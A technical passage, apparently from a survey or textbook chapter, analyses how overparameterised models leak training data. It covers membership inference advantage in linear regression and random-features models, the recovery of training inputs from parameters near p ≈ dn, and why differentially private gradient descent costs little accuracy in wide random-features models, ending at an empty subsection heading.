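That equivalence does not hold for photographs. Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, in which the rule is telling cats from dogs and the facts are cars with random labels. Two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ performed differently on this task, although the trade-off between rule and facts remained. The researchers then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars, froze the learned features and refitted the last layer with different ridge penalties. With random features, the model failed to recall a substantial fraction of the car labels at the penalty that was best for cats and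 dogs. With features learned by a four-layer network, it recalled all of them at the best penalty, and its test error was much lower.

Learned features can thus largely remove a trade-off that fixed features impose. But cars look different from cats and dogs, so a trained network could treat cars separately, whereas facts in the theoretical model look like any other input. The experiment does not show whether feature learning would help as much if the exceptions were also cats and dogs.

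## Detecting whether an example was in the training set

In the earlier example of a clinic's model, the outsider knew each person's outcome and could recognise patients by how closely the prediction matched that outcome. In *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) proved that loss-based attacks can be almost perfect in nonlinear regression when training reaches a small enough loss.

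Detection is harder for an attacker who does not know the label, such as an insurer who has someone's record but not the diagnosis. Tan and colleagues studied this case to test whether extra parameters make detection easier.

### The best attack without the label

In this setup, a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a random training input or a new input from the same distribution. The attacker sees the input x₀ and the model's output ŷ, knows the training method and the data distribution, and guesses whether x₀ was in the training set. The membership advantage is the attacker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

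The model is a linear regression on Gaussian inputs with D coordinates. It uses only the first p coordinates and is the minimum-norm fit to n samples, where p > n. Each true coefficient is random with variance 1/D, and the label noise has variance σ².

The best attacker uses a likelihood-ratio test, answering "member" whenever the observed output is more likely for a training input than for a new one. For a given x₀, both output distributions are Gaussian with mean zero in the limit of large sizes, so the test depends only on their variances.

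On a training input, the output equals the label, so its variance is

σ₁² = σ² + ‖x₀‖²/D,

whatever p is. On a new input it is

σ₀² = (n/p) · (1/D + (1 + σ² − p/D)/(p − n − 1)) · ‖x₀,ₚ‖²,

where x₀,ₚ holds the first p coordinates of x₀. The 1/D term comes from the true coefficients, of which n samples reveal only a part. The other term comes from the label noise and from the D − p unseen coordinates, which act as noise. With more parameters, the model can fit this noise with a shorter weight vector, so its outputs on new inputs shrink.

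When σ₁ is larger than σ₀, the attacker answers "member" if |ŷ| exceeds a threshold α, where

α² = σ₀²σ₁² ln(σ₁²/σ₀²)/(σ₁² − σ₀²).

If G is a standard Gaussian number, the advantage is P(|G| > α/σ₁) − P(|G| > α/σ₀).

This example uses n = 400, D = 20,000, σ² = 1 and an input of typical length, which gives σ₁² = 2. At p = 10n, σ₀² is 400 × (0.00005 + 1.8/3,599) = 0.220, and the threshold α is 0.74. The test error in the table includes the noise in new labels.

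| p/n | σ₀² | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 8.00 | 82.6% | 50.3% | 0.32 | 9.96 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 31.8% | 31.6% | 0.00 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 49.8% | 17.3% | 0.32 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 60.1% | 11.5% | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 77.7% | 4.6% | 0.73 | 2.00 |

The attacker's advantage vanishes near p = 2n because the two variances are about equal there. When D is large, σ₀² is about (1 + σ²)n/(p − n), which equals the label variance 1 + σ² at p = 2n. Closer to the interpolation threshold, outputs on new inputs vary more than the labels do, so the attacker reverses the rule and flags small outputs as training examples.

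The risk rises from p = 2n onwards while the test error falls, which Tan and colleagues present as a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. But with σ² = 1, predicting zero everywhere would give a test error of 2 and reveal nothing about the training set. The regression's test error is never below 2 for p between n and D. It has too few samples to learn 20,000 coefficients, so this setup shows memorisation with almost no learning.

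The example also shows that the gap between training and test error can be a misleading measure of risk. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that most attacks on trained classifiers become more accurate as the gap between training and test accuracy grows. In this example, the training error is always zero, so the gap equals the test error. As p increases from 10n to 50n, the gap falls from 2.18 to 2.00, but the advantage rises from 0.49 to 0.73.

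Removing parameters is no better a defence than adding noise to the outputs. The test error equals 1 + σ² + σ₀² − 2n/D, so it depends on p only through σ₀². If the owner keeps all 20,000 parameters and adds noise of variance 0.18 to the outputs on inputs outside the training set, the variance of those outputs rises to 0.22. Both the advantage and the test error then match those at p = 10n.

### From linear regression to random features

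The theorem covers only linear regression on Gaussian data. For random ReLU features, Tan and colleagues ran a simulation with n = 100, D = 5,000 and unit noise. They estimated the two output distributions from histograms and found that the advantage increases with p when p is much larger than n.

The test error formulas for the RF model show how high the advantage can go. If the attacker does not know the coefficients β of a linear target, the variance of the output on a new input is

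F₁²(B − 1 + 2c) + τ²V,

and on a training input it is the label variance F₁² + τ². In the earlier ReLU example with n = 3d, F₁² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, these are 0.899 + 0.645 · n/(p − n) and 1.5. They are equal at p ≈ 2.07n, so the dip is in nearly the same place as in linear regression. Beyond the dip, the advantage rises to 0.10 at p = 10n and levels off at 0.12, however wide the model becomes.

With n = 0.02d, as in the simulation, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.79. The difference comes from how much the model has learned. With n = 3d, it predicts new labels fairly well, so its outputs vary almost as much on new inputs as on training inputs. With n = 0.02d, it has learned very little, so its outputs on new inputs are close to zero. Likewise, in the linear theorem, the advantage approaches 1 only if D is much larger than n. For a fixed dataset, extra width therefore increases the risk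 in an RF model only up to a limit, which can be low.

The attacker's knowledge can affect the advantage much more than width does. In the n = 3d example, an attacker who knew β could subtract the true value βᵀx₀ from the output and reach an advantage of about 0.23, while one who knew the label would reach 1.

A similar result holds for a network that trains both layers. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU classifiers at the solutions that gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards. If the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, the output has the same size m on every training input with high probability, and is much smaller than m on a new one. For inputs on a sphere, the paper's condition requires n to be well below √d. The bound does not depend on the network's width, so here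 too the risk comes from having few samples in a high dimension.

### When a ridge penalty raises the risk

Tan and colleagues found that a ridge penalty increases the attacker's advantage in linear regression when p is much larger than n, even though it reduces overfitting. The penalty shrinks the outputs on training inputs, but it shrinks those on new inputs by a larger factor, and the attack depends only on the ratio of the two output variances.

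The ratio has a simple form when D is much larger than p, because the labels are then almost pure noise to the model. Without a penalty, σ₁²/σ₀² is p/n − 1, and it rises towards p/n + 1 as the penalty grows. This increases the advantage from 0 to 0.26 at p = 2n, from 0.48 to 0.52 at p = 10n, and by less than 0.01 at p = 50n. The penalty therefore has little effect where the model is most exposed. A strong penalty also makes all outputs tiny, so rounding them could hide the difference from an attacker.

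In the RF model, a ridge penalty can raise or lower the advantage of an attacker who does not know the label. For a very wide ReLU model with n = 3d and τ² = 0.5, the penalty that minimises test error lowers this advantage from 0.12 to 0.10, while an extremely strong penalty raises it to 0.14. The penalty that minimises test error has a much larger effect on an attacker who knows the label. It leaves small errors on the training samples, so an attacker who looks only at the size of the error has an advantage of 0.65 instead of 1.

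### Tuning size and regularisation together

The follow-up by the same group, *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, studies classification by an attacker who does know the label. For logistic regression, it describes the effect of training on a single sample. Let v be the output at that sample when training leaves it out, and let its label y be 0 or 1. In the limit of large sizes, including the sample moves the output to the solution z of

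z = v + γ(y − 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)),

where γ is a positive number that depends on the data, the size and the penalty. For example, if v = −1, y = 1 and γ = 2, then z = 0, so the loss at this sample falls from 1.31 to 0.69. The attacker looks for this pull towards the label, which is the counterpart of leave-one-out stability for the logistic loss.

The follow-up confirms part of the earlier result. At any fixed ridge penalty, the advantage of an attacker who flags examples with low loss as training examples tends to 1 as the model becomes extremely overparameterised. The same happens when most of the added features are unrelated to the labels and mainly absorb noise. In that case, larger models can also predict better.

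If the ridge penalty grows with the model, a larger model can leak less than a smaller one with the same test error. Neural networks showed the same pattern with early stopping in place of the ridge penalty. Wider networks predicted better but leaked more when training stopped at the lowest validation error. When each network was instead stopped at the same membership advantage, the wider ones trained for fewer passes over the data and still had lower test error.

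Stopping early helps because the advantage can keep rising after the test error has levelled off. The group does not claim that this works for every model or every kind of regularisation. (Differentially private training avoids the trade-off in a different way, by limiting the influence of each sample whatever the model's size.)

### Tests on larger networks

Experiments on trained networks show mixed results for penalties. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tested an L2 penalty, which is a ridge penalty on all the weights, in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025). On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, a moderate penalty lowered the advantage from 13.9% to 4.9% and slightly improved test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two weaker penalties lowered the advantage only from 22% to about 20%. The strongest nearly eliminated it but cut test accuracy from 88% to 60%.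 *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that a penalty made no significant difference in fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices.

Khalil and colleagues measured an advantage of 28% for an image network with 11 million parameters and 22% for one with 0.8 million. This is weak evidence that size increases the advantage, since the two networks have different architectures and the larger one also had lower test accuracy.

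Language models provide a better test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on that text and some not. With a fixed set of 8.3 million texts, the attack worked better on larger models, as the theorem would suggest.

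The pattern disappeared when the amount of data grew in proportion to model size. Success here is the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random example outside the training set, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.59 for the model with 10 million parameters, 0.70 at 85 million, 0.55 at 489 million and 0.55 at 1 billion. Repeated passes over the same data clearly increased success, from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

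In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a simple loss-based attack depends on the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. They fitted a curve to small models and tested it on two larger ones, using texts of 64 tokens. Guessing also scores 0.5 on their measure of success.

| Tokens per parameter | Predicted score | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
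|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The two models leak about equally at the same ratio, even though one is more than twelve times larger. This fits the role of p/n in the linear theorem. Current language models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and the curve predicts that the attack does no better than chance on an average text in that range. This prediction may not hold for stronger attacks, since Hayes and colleagues did better than chance at 20 tokens per parameter.

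### Risk to individual samples

An attack's average advantage can be low even when a few people are at high risk. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) therefore reports how many members an attack finds at a low false positive rate, a common measure in recent work. When the attack may wrongly flag at most 1% of non-members, it finds 39% of members for the linear model with p = 10n and about 5% for the very wide ReLU model with n = 3d.

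Some samples are also much easier to detect than others. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, calculated the risk for a single sample in Gaussian linear regression with more samples than parameters. Including the sample in training lowers the expected loss on it by about

2ε²h/(n − p),

where ε is the difference between its label and the true function. The leverage h measures how unusual its input is and averages p. With n = 10,000, p = 100 and unit noise, a typical sample has ε² = 1 and h = 100, so its loss falls by 0.02. If the input has twice the typical leverage and the label is three standard deviations from its expected value, the loss falls by 0.36, which is 18 times as much.

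The last layer of most networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues applied the same idea to the features that a trained network feeds into that layer. Their score can be computed from the one trained model alone, and it identified the samples most exposed to strong attacks better than the training loss or gradient size did.

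## Recovering the training data from the parameters

Membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has, but someone who holds the model's parameters may be able to reconstruct the training inputs. Iurada and colleagues found that in the RF model, the inputs become recoverable only when the number of parameters p is well above dn, the total count of numbers in the training inputs. This is far more than the n parameters needed to fit the labels.

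### Counting equations and unknowns

The trained parameters are a weighted sum of the training samples' feature vectors:

θ* = α₁φ(Vx₁) + … + αₙφ(Vxₙ).

For someone who knows θ*, V and φ, this is a system of p equations, one for each entry of θ*. If the inputs have known length, each of the n inputs has d − 1 free coordinates, and its coefficient αᵢ is one more unknown. The system therefore has dn unknowns and generally has many solutions when p < dn. Fitting the labels takes fewer parameters because it requires solving only n equations.

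The earlier example with two samples and three features has p = 3 and dn = 4, so there is one fewer equation than unknowns. Its parameters (2, −1, 1) came from training on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 3 and 0. Training on the inputs (0.95, 0.32) and (0.45, 0.89) with labels 2.53 and 0.89 gives the same parameters, up to rounding. All four inputs have length one, so we cannot tell from θ* which pair the model trained on.

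### Why only the training points fit

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. The main theorem of Iurada and colleagues gives a form of uniqueness, but it assumes that the attacker knows the whole subspace spanned by the training features (the set of all their weighted sums), rather than only θ*. The theorem applies to n candidate points of length √d whose features can be combined, as weighted sums, to give the features of every training sample. If p is much larger than dn, then with high probability every candidate is close to some training input, at a distance that is a vanishing fraction of √d as the sizes grow.

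The proof starts by comparing dimensions. The n training feature vectors are linearly independent, and n candidate feature vectors span them all, so both sets span the same subspace. The features of any candidate x̂ are therefore a weighted sum of the training features, with some coefficients a₁, …, aₙ. Let ρᵢ = xᵢᵀx̂/d be the correlation between the candidate and training input i. The theorem assumes an activation without a constant or quadratic part, so everything beyond the linear part has degree three or higher. Comparing these higher parts on both sides gives

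aᵢ ≈ (μ₃²ρᵢ³ + μ₄²ρᵢ⁴ + …) / (μ₃² + μ₄² + …) and a₁² + … + aₙ² ≈ 1.

By the first relation, |aᵢ| is at most about |ρᵢ|³. Since the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, the squares of the sizeable correlations add up to at most about 1. The coefficients can satisfy the second relation only if a single correlation is close to 1 or −1. For example, a candidate halfway between two training inputs has a correlation of 0.71 with each. Its coefficients are at most 0.35, so their squares add up to at most 0.25 instead of the required 1.

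The condition on p is needed to rule out every possible candidate at once. For one fixed candidate, the random draw of V shifts each of these comparisons by about 1/√p. For the worst candidate on a d-dimensional sphere, the shift is about √(d/p), and over n training samples it adds up to √(dn/p), ignoring logarithms. This total is small only when p is much larger than dn.

### Linear activations and flipped signs

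With a linear activation, the argument fails however large p is. The coefficients are then aᵢ = ρᵢ, and for the halfway candidate their squares add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The points (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 have features that span the same space as those of x₁ and x₂. The parameters contain even less information about the data, because θ* = V(α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ) depends on the data only through one weighted sum, which has d entries.

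The sign of an input can also be ambiguous. The activation tanh is odd, so the feature vectors of x and −x differ only in sign and span the same line. ReLU is neither odd nor even, but it is the sum of u/2 and |u|/2. The curved part, |u|/2, is the same for an image and its negative. The linear part enters θ* only through one weighted sum of all the inputs, so it does little to determine individual signs. In one run with ReLU, Iurada and colleagues recovered some training images as photographic negatives. With ReLU + tanh and the same random seed, no flipped images appeared. The theorem excludes flips by requiring the activation to have nonzero Hermite coefficients of both an odd and an even degree above two.

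### What the proofs leave open

The theorem also requires that n grows no faster than d, that p grows faster than dn·log²d, and that the activation has no kinks. ReLU fails several of the conditions on the activation, and tanh does not meet the condition on signs. Iurada and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, but most of their experiments use ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

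The theorem also does not guarantee that the candidates cover the whole training set, since several of them could be near-copies of the same sample. A second theorem rules this out for n = 2. Combining the features of two near-copies of x₁ with large coefficients of opposite sign amplifies their small difference, which gives a new direction in addition to the features of x₁. The proof shows that this direction cannot reproduce the nonlinear part of the features of x₂. For larger n, the proof would have to treat each way in which candidates can coincide separately, and the number of ways grows quickly with n.

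The largest gap is between knowing the subspace and knowing only θ*, a single vector in it. With a purely quadratic activation, for example, the features depend on an input x only through the matrix xxᵀ, so θ* depends only on the sum of the matrices αᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. If x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular and have equal coefficients, replacing them with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 leaves this sum unchanged. The features of these new points lie outside the subspace, so someone who knew the subspace could reject them, but θ* alone is not enough to rule them out.

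Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, found the same pattern in two-layer networks with both layers trained on the logistic loss. At the solutions training tends towards, the parameters reveal one weighted sum of the inputs if the activation is linear, and one weighted sum of matrices if it is quadratic. If the activation is a power of degree three or higher, the parameters almost always determine the individual samples on the classification margin, provided the inputs are linearly independent and the neurons are varied enough. For a cubic activation, this requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons.

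In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved that θ* alone can be enough to recover the training data of an RF model of finite width. Their theorem covers bounded activations such as tanh and adds a random offset to each feature, which also removes the sign ambiguity. It assumes that no coefficient αᵢ is close to zero and that the attacker solves the equations exactly. It requires a width of at least order d·n⁴. For 100 samples, that is a million times dn, so the theorem does not explain why recovery already succeeds near dn in experiments. If all inputs lie in a known subspace of dimension r, then r replaces d in the theorem's width bound.

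An attacker may not need the parameters to recover the training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) studies kernel methods, which correspond to RF models of unlimited width. It proves that, for many kernels, the outputs at slightly more than n(d + 2) random points determine the training inputs exactly. For 100 colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 307,400 outputs. The count is again close to dn, but here it is the number of outputs the attacker observes rather than the size of the model.

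### Experiments on images

To test recovery from θ* alone, Iurada and colleagues measured how far θ* lies outside the span of the candidates' features. Let P be the projection onto that span. The quantity

‖θ* − Pθ*‖²

is zero for the true training inputs, and they searched numerically for candidates that make it zero. They scored the result by the average distance between each training input and its matched candidate, divided by √d. A perfect match scores 0, and two perpendicular inputs score about 1.4.

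The main test used the same 50 frog and 50 truck images from CIFAR-10, for which dn = 307,200. The reconstruction error stayed high as p rose more than three orders of magnitude above the interpolation threshold, and fell only when p was of order dn. At p = 10dn, about 3.1 million features, the recovered images looked almost identical to the originals. The same two thresholds appeared for random points on spheres of several dimensions.

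Between the thresholds, the search still reached zero, but with the wrong images. To see why, the researchers measured how much of each training sample's features lay outside the span of the candidates' features. This remainder was large until p reached about dn and then dropped sharply. So in these experiments, above the threshold, candidates that reproduced θ* also reproduced the whole subspace, as the theorem assumes. Nobody has proved that this always happens near dn, or that a gradient-based search must find the right solution.

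A ridge penalty offers almost no protection. It changes the coefficients αᵢ, but θ* remains a weighted sum of the training features, so the true inputs still solve the equations. Even very strong penalties barely changed the threshold. Pruning sets some of the trained weights to zero, which moves θ* out of the subspace spanned by the training features. In the simulations, recovery after heavier pruning needed a larger p but remained possible.

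Below dn, recovering the whole dataset is probably impossible for any method. At fixed numerical precision, p parameters hold a number of bits proportional to p, and the inputs contain a number proportional to dn. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues fitted all its labels with 1.65 million parameters, while its training images contain 154 million numbers. This does not make single images safe. Iurada and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who already has all the other samples can recover the last one in some models of this size, and they suspect that unusual samples may also be exposed below dn. (Differential privacy covers these samples too.)

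### Networks with trained features

Iurada and colleagues also tested networks in which every layer is trained. The threshold then depends on the number of parameters in the last layer. Gradient descent starts from random weights here, so only the change in the last layer's weights can be a weighted sum of features, and the features shift during training. The method therefore needs the trained weights of all layers and the initial weights of the last layer. Published models usually do not include those initial weights.

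For two-layer ReLU networks and ResNets trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, the reconstruction error began to fall once the last layer had more than dn parameters. The table lists the sizes for which the researchers showed recovered images.

| Model | Training images | dn | Last-layer parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF model | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 307,200 | 3.1 million |
| RF model | 20 from Tiny-ImageNet | 245,760 | 2.5 million |
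| Two-layer network | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 307,200 | 1.2 million |
| Vision transformer | 5 from CIFAR-10 | 15,360 | 61,000 |

The two-layer network in the table has ten outputs, so the 1.2 million parameters in its last layer imply about 123,000 hidden neurons and another 377 million parameters in the first layer. This is a very large network for 100 small images, and none of the tests comes close to the ratio of data to parameters in ordinary training.

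The choice of loss made little difference. RF models trained with the logistic loss on 100 random points in 100 dimensions had the usual threshold near dn, and two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for several classes, behaved much like those trained with squared loss. The results are similar because the gradients of these losses with respect to the last layer are all weighted sums of feature vectors.

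Training the first layer can help the attacker. Each gradient step changes the first-layer weights along the training inputs, so the attacker can use the total change to estimate the subspace in which the inputs lie. Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic points from a 30-dimensional subspace of a 60-dimensional space. Restricting the search to the estimated subspace gave good reconstructions at about half the network width required without the restriction.

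*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on an earlier reconstruction attack on ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss. It proves that if the training inputs do not span the whole input space, infinitely many other datasets satisfy the attack's equations, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. The construction splits a training point x into two points on either side of it, x + aν and x − bν, without changing which neurons are active. ReLU features are linear as long as the active neurons stay the same, so a weighted average of the two new feature vectors equals the old one.

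The proof uses the limit of long training, where the weights have grown so much that their starting values no longer matter. Every first-layer weight vector is then a combination of training inputs, so moving a point perpendicular to all those inputs affects no neuron. In the RF model, the frozen random weights cover every direction, so any movement affects at least one neuron. The attacker in *No Prior, No Leakage* also does not know the length of the inputs or the number of samples, both of which Iurada and colleagues build into their search. The number of samples matters less, since in their tests a search with too many candidates returned the full training set plus duplicates. The two results are therefore compatible, but success with randomly initialised networks and normalised images does not carry over to every trained network.

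### The link to smooth interpolation

The number dn also appears in a result about robustness. A model is robust if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels robustly takes at least about dn parameters. Let L be the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it, for inputs of length about one. If a model with p parameters fits the noisy training labels more closely than the true function does, then L is at least of order √(dn/p), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the CIFAR-10 example, this lower bound is about 55 at p = n and about 1 at p = dn.

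The proof uses a counting argument. For well-spread inputs in a high dimension d, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). After rounding the parameters, a family with p parameters contains roughly e^p different functions, so we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about dn parameters are enough, by placing a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each training input xᵢ. The parameters of this function are the n inputs and their labels, or n(d + 1) numbers, so anyone can read the training data directly from them. Iurada and colleagues see the shared threshold as a sign that robustness and reconstruction are inherently connected.

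The RF model itself does not support a close connection. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) proved that RF models with μ₁ ≠ 0 and noisy labels do not become robust at any width, provided that n is well below d^(3/2) and the activation is smooth enough. Adding features does not remove the model's linear part, which is sensitive to small changes in the input. If a linear function has outputs of typical size 1, moving an input by 1% of its length in the worst direction changes the output by 0.01·√d, which is 0.55 for d = 3,072. By contrast, the neural tangent kernel model with an even activation has no linear part, and it becomes robust once p is well above dn.

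An RF model with far more than dn parameters can thus reveal its training data without being robust. The thresholds for robustness and data recovery are the same because both come from counting the numbers needed to specify n points in d dimensions, but reaching that size does not guarantee either outcome for every model.

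## Training with differential privacy at little cost in accuracy

The minimum-norm interpolator can reveal who was in the training set and, with enough parameters, the training inputs. Differentially private gradient descent (DP-GD) trains the same model with added noise and stops before it fits the labels exactly. Bombari and Mondelli proved that for a very wide RF model with enough samples, the resulting loss of accuracy vanishes as the problem size grows. Their bound on this loss does not depend on the number of parameters, so the noise need not ruin a model with millions of them.

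### DP-GD line by line

The owner of the data chooses a step size η, a number of steps T, a clipping length C and the privacy parameters ε and δ. Training starts from θ = 0 and repeats four operations T times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each sample separately. For sample i it is gᵢ = 2(φ(Vxᵢ)ᵀθ − yᵢ)φ(Vxᵢ).
2. If gᵢ is longer than C, shorten it to length C without changing its direction.
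3. Average the n resulting vectors to get ḡ.
4. Replace θ by θ − ηḡ + √η·(2C/n)·σz, where z holds p fresh standard Gaussian numbers.

The owner then publishes the final θ. The noise level is

σ = √(8ηT log(1/δ))/ε,

with natural logarithms here and below. Many implementations use a random batch of samples at each step, but Bombari and Mondelli use all of them to keep the analysis simple.

Because of clipping, replacing one person's record changes ḡ by at most 2C/n, which shifts a single step by at most 2ηC/n. The noise in that direction has standard deviation √η·(2C/n)·σ, so the shift is at most ε/√(8T log(1/δ)) standard deviations, which is small enough for the noise to hide it.

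The shifts add up over the T steps, and their total effect can be measured by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a training run under the two datasets. In the worst case, this logarithm is Gaussian with mean ε²/(16 log(1/δ)) and variance ε²/(8 log(1/δ)). If ε is at most 8 log(1/δ), the logarithm exceeds ε only when it is at least √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations above its mean, which happens with probability at most δ. Training is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private. The argument assumes nothing about the data, so the guarantee holds even if the replaced sample is very unusual.

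In the earlier example with two samples and three features, the first sample has features (1, 0, 1) and label 3. Its gradient at θ = 0 is (−6, 0, −6), with length 8.5. Clipping with C = 4 shortens it to (−2.83, 0, −2.83). The second sample has label 0 and a zero gradient, so ḡ is (−1.41, 0, −1.41), and a step with η = 0.1 moves θ to (0.14, 0, 0.14) before noise is added. For T = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 12, which makes the result useless. With 10,000 samples, half like the first and half like the second, the step before noise is the same, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0024.

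### Why more parameters looked costly

Each step adds noise to all p coordinates. If the noise has standard deviation s in each, the whole noise vector has a length of about s√p, so a model with four times as many parameters gets a noise vector twice as long. A well-known result of Bassily and colleagues seems to confirm the worry. For convex losses with bounded slope and parameters in a bounded region, private training costs extra test error of order

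1/√n + √p/(nε).

*On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) describes this rate as tight, meaning that no private algorithm can improve on it across all problems of this kind. Some practitioners have therefore reduced the number of parameters they train privately, though others have had better results with larger models.

For n = 50,000 and ε = 1, the second term is only 0.004 at p = n and reaches 1 at p = 2.5 billion. But the rate omits a factor, the slope of the loss times the radius of the region, which is of order n in an overparameterised RF model. The matrix K = ΦΦᵀ has eigenvalues of at least about μ⋆²p, so θ* has a length of order √(n/p), and the region's radius must be at least that large. Feature vectors have length of order √p, so somewhere in the region the output reaches order √n and the gradient reaches order √n·√p. Multiplying this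 gradient by the radius √(n/p) gives n. The bound becomes √n + √p/ε, which is larger than the order-1 error of a model that always outputs zero.

Bombari and Mondelli checked other bounds in the same way. Some do not contain p. At ε = 1, and up to logarithms, these are the same factor n divided by √n, so they still grow as √n. Even if the loss had bounded slope, they would be of order 1 and guarantee nothing. Another bound replaces p with the trace of a matrix that limits the curvature of the loss, but for random features this trace is also of order p.

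A more recent bound for private random features also depends on the number of features, M. In *Optimal differentially private kernel learning with random projection* (2025), the term added for privacy is of order M/((nε)²λ), up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the ridge penalty. The paper chooses M based on λ instead of letting it grow freely.

These are all upper bounds, so they do not show that private training of a wide RF model must fail. They hold for even the worst θ in a large region, whereas training follows one path starting from zero.

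### The theorem

Bombari and Mondelli published their result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They compare the test error of the DP-GD solution with that of θ*, the solution of ordinary gradient descent run to convergence. Up to logarithms, and with high probability, the two differ by at most the order of

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)).

The first term comes from the noise and the other two from stopping early. All three go to zero when n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^(3/2), and ε is much larger than d/n. Since d/n goes to zero, ε can shrink too, so privacy can get stronger as the dataset grows.

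The accuracy bound needs several assumptions:

- **Samples.** n is much larger than d·log²d and much smaller than d^(3/2)/log³d.
- **Width.** p is at least of order n², but no larger than some fixed power of n.
- **Activation.** φ is nonlinear and has bounded slope, with μ₁ ≠ 0 and μ₀ = μ₂ = 0. This covers tanh but not ReLU.
- **Data.** The inputs have length √d, no heavy tails and substantial variation in every direction, and the labels are bounded.
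- **Training.** The step size η goes to zero, and ε/√log(1/δ) is much larger than d·log⁵n/n.

Bombari and Mondelli believe that it would be enough for p to be much larger than n, and that the conditions on μ₀ and μ₂ are assumed for convenience. They attribute the present limits on n and p to the difficulty of analysing clipping.

"Free" here means in comparison with θ*, which is itself not very accurate in this setting. With n between d and d^(3/2), the interpolator learns only the linear part of the target. If the label is the sign of uᵀx for Gaussian inputs and a fixed unit vector u, the linear part has power 2/π, so even θ* has a squared error of about 0.36, compared with 1 for predicting zero. A private linear regression on the d raw coordinates should do about as well, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the wide model for such a task. The theorem is interesting because it shows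 that the very large number of extra parameters does no harm.

### How the proof works

#### Noisy training in continuous time

With small steps, DP-GD approaches a process in continuous time. The noise in one step has variance ηΣ² per coordinate, where Σ = 2Cσ/n. A stretch of time t contains t/η steps, so the variances add up to tΣ² whatever the step size. As η goes to zero, the parameters follow

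dΘ = −∇L_C(Θ) dt + Σ dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk in p dimensions. Training lasts for a total time τ = ηT. L_C is the loss whose gradients are the clipped ones. It is quadratic as long as a sample's error is small and grows only linearly after that. This change of slope makes the equation hard to solve, so the next step is to show that it never matters.

#### Clipping never acts

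Bombari and Mondelli set the clipping threshold to C = √p·log²n. Feature vectors have length of order √p, so a gradient is clipped only if the model's error on that sample is at least of order log²n. They compare the clipped training path with the one the same equation produces under the ordinary quadratic loss, without clipping but with the same random noise. If no error on the unclipped path gets that large, the two paths coincide.

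The proof uses leave-one-out stability to bound the error on every training sample. A bound on the average training loss would be too weak, because one sample can have an error of order √n even when the average over all n samples is of order 1. For a model trained without sample i, xᵢ is a new input, so the model's output there is unlikely to be large. Adding the sample back moves the final parameters by only about 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors. Since the feature vector has length √p, the output changes by at most a logarithmic amount. The proof extends this comparison to every earlier moment of training and shows that, without noise, all n errors stay of order log n throughout.

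The noise could also push an output past the clipping level. Gradient descent pulls the parameters back towards a good fit, so ignoring this pull can only overstate the noise's effect. Without the pull, the accumulated noise is a random walk, whose largest value is of the same order as its typical final value. With the assumed ε, the noise also contributes at most order log n to any training output, well below the clipping level.

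#### A process with an exact solution

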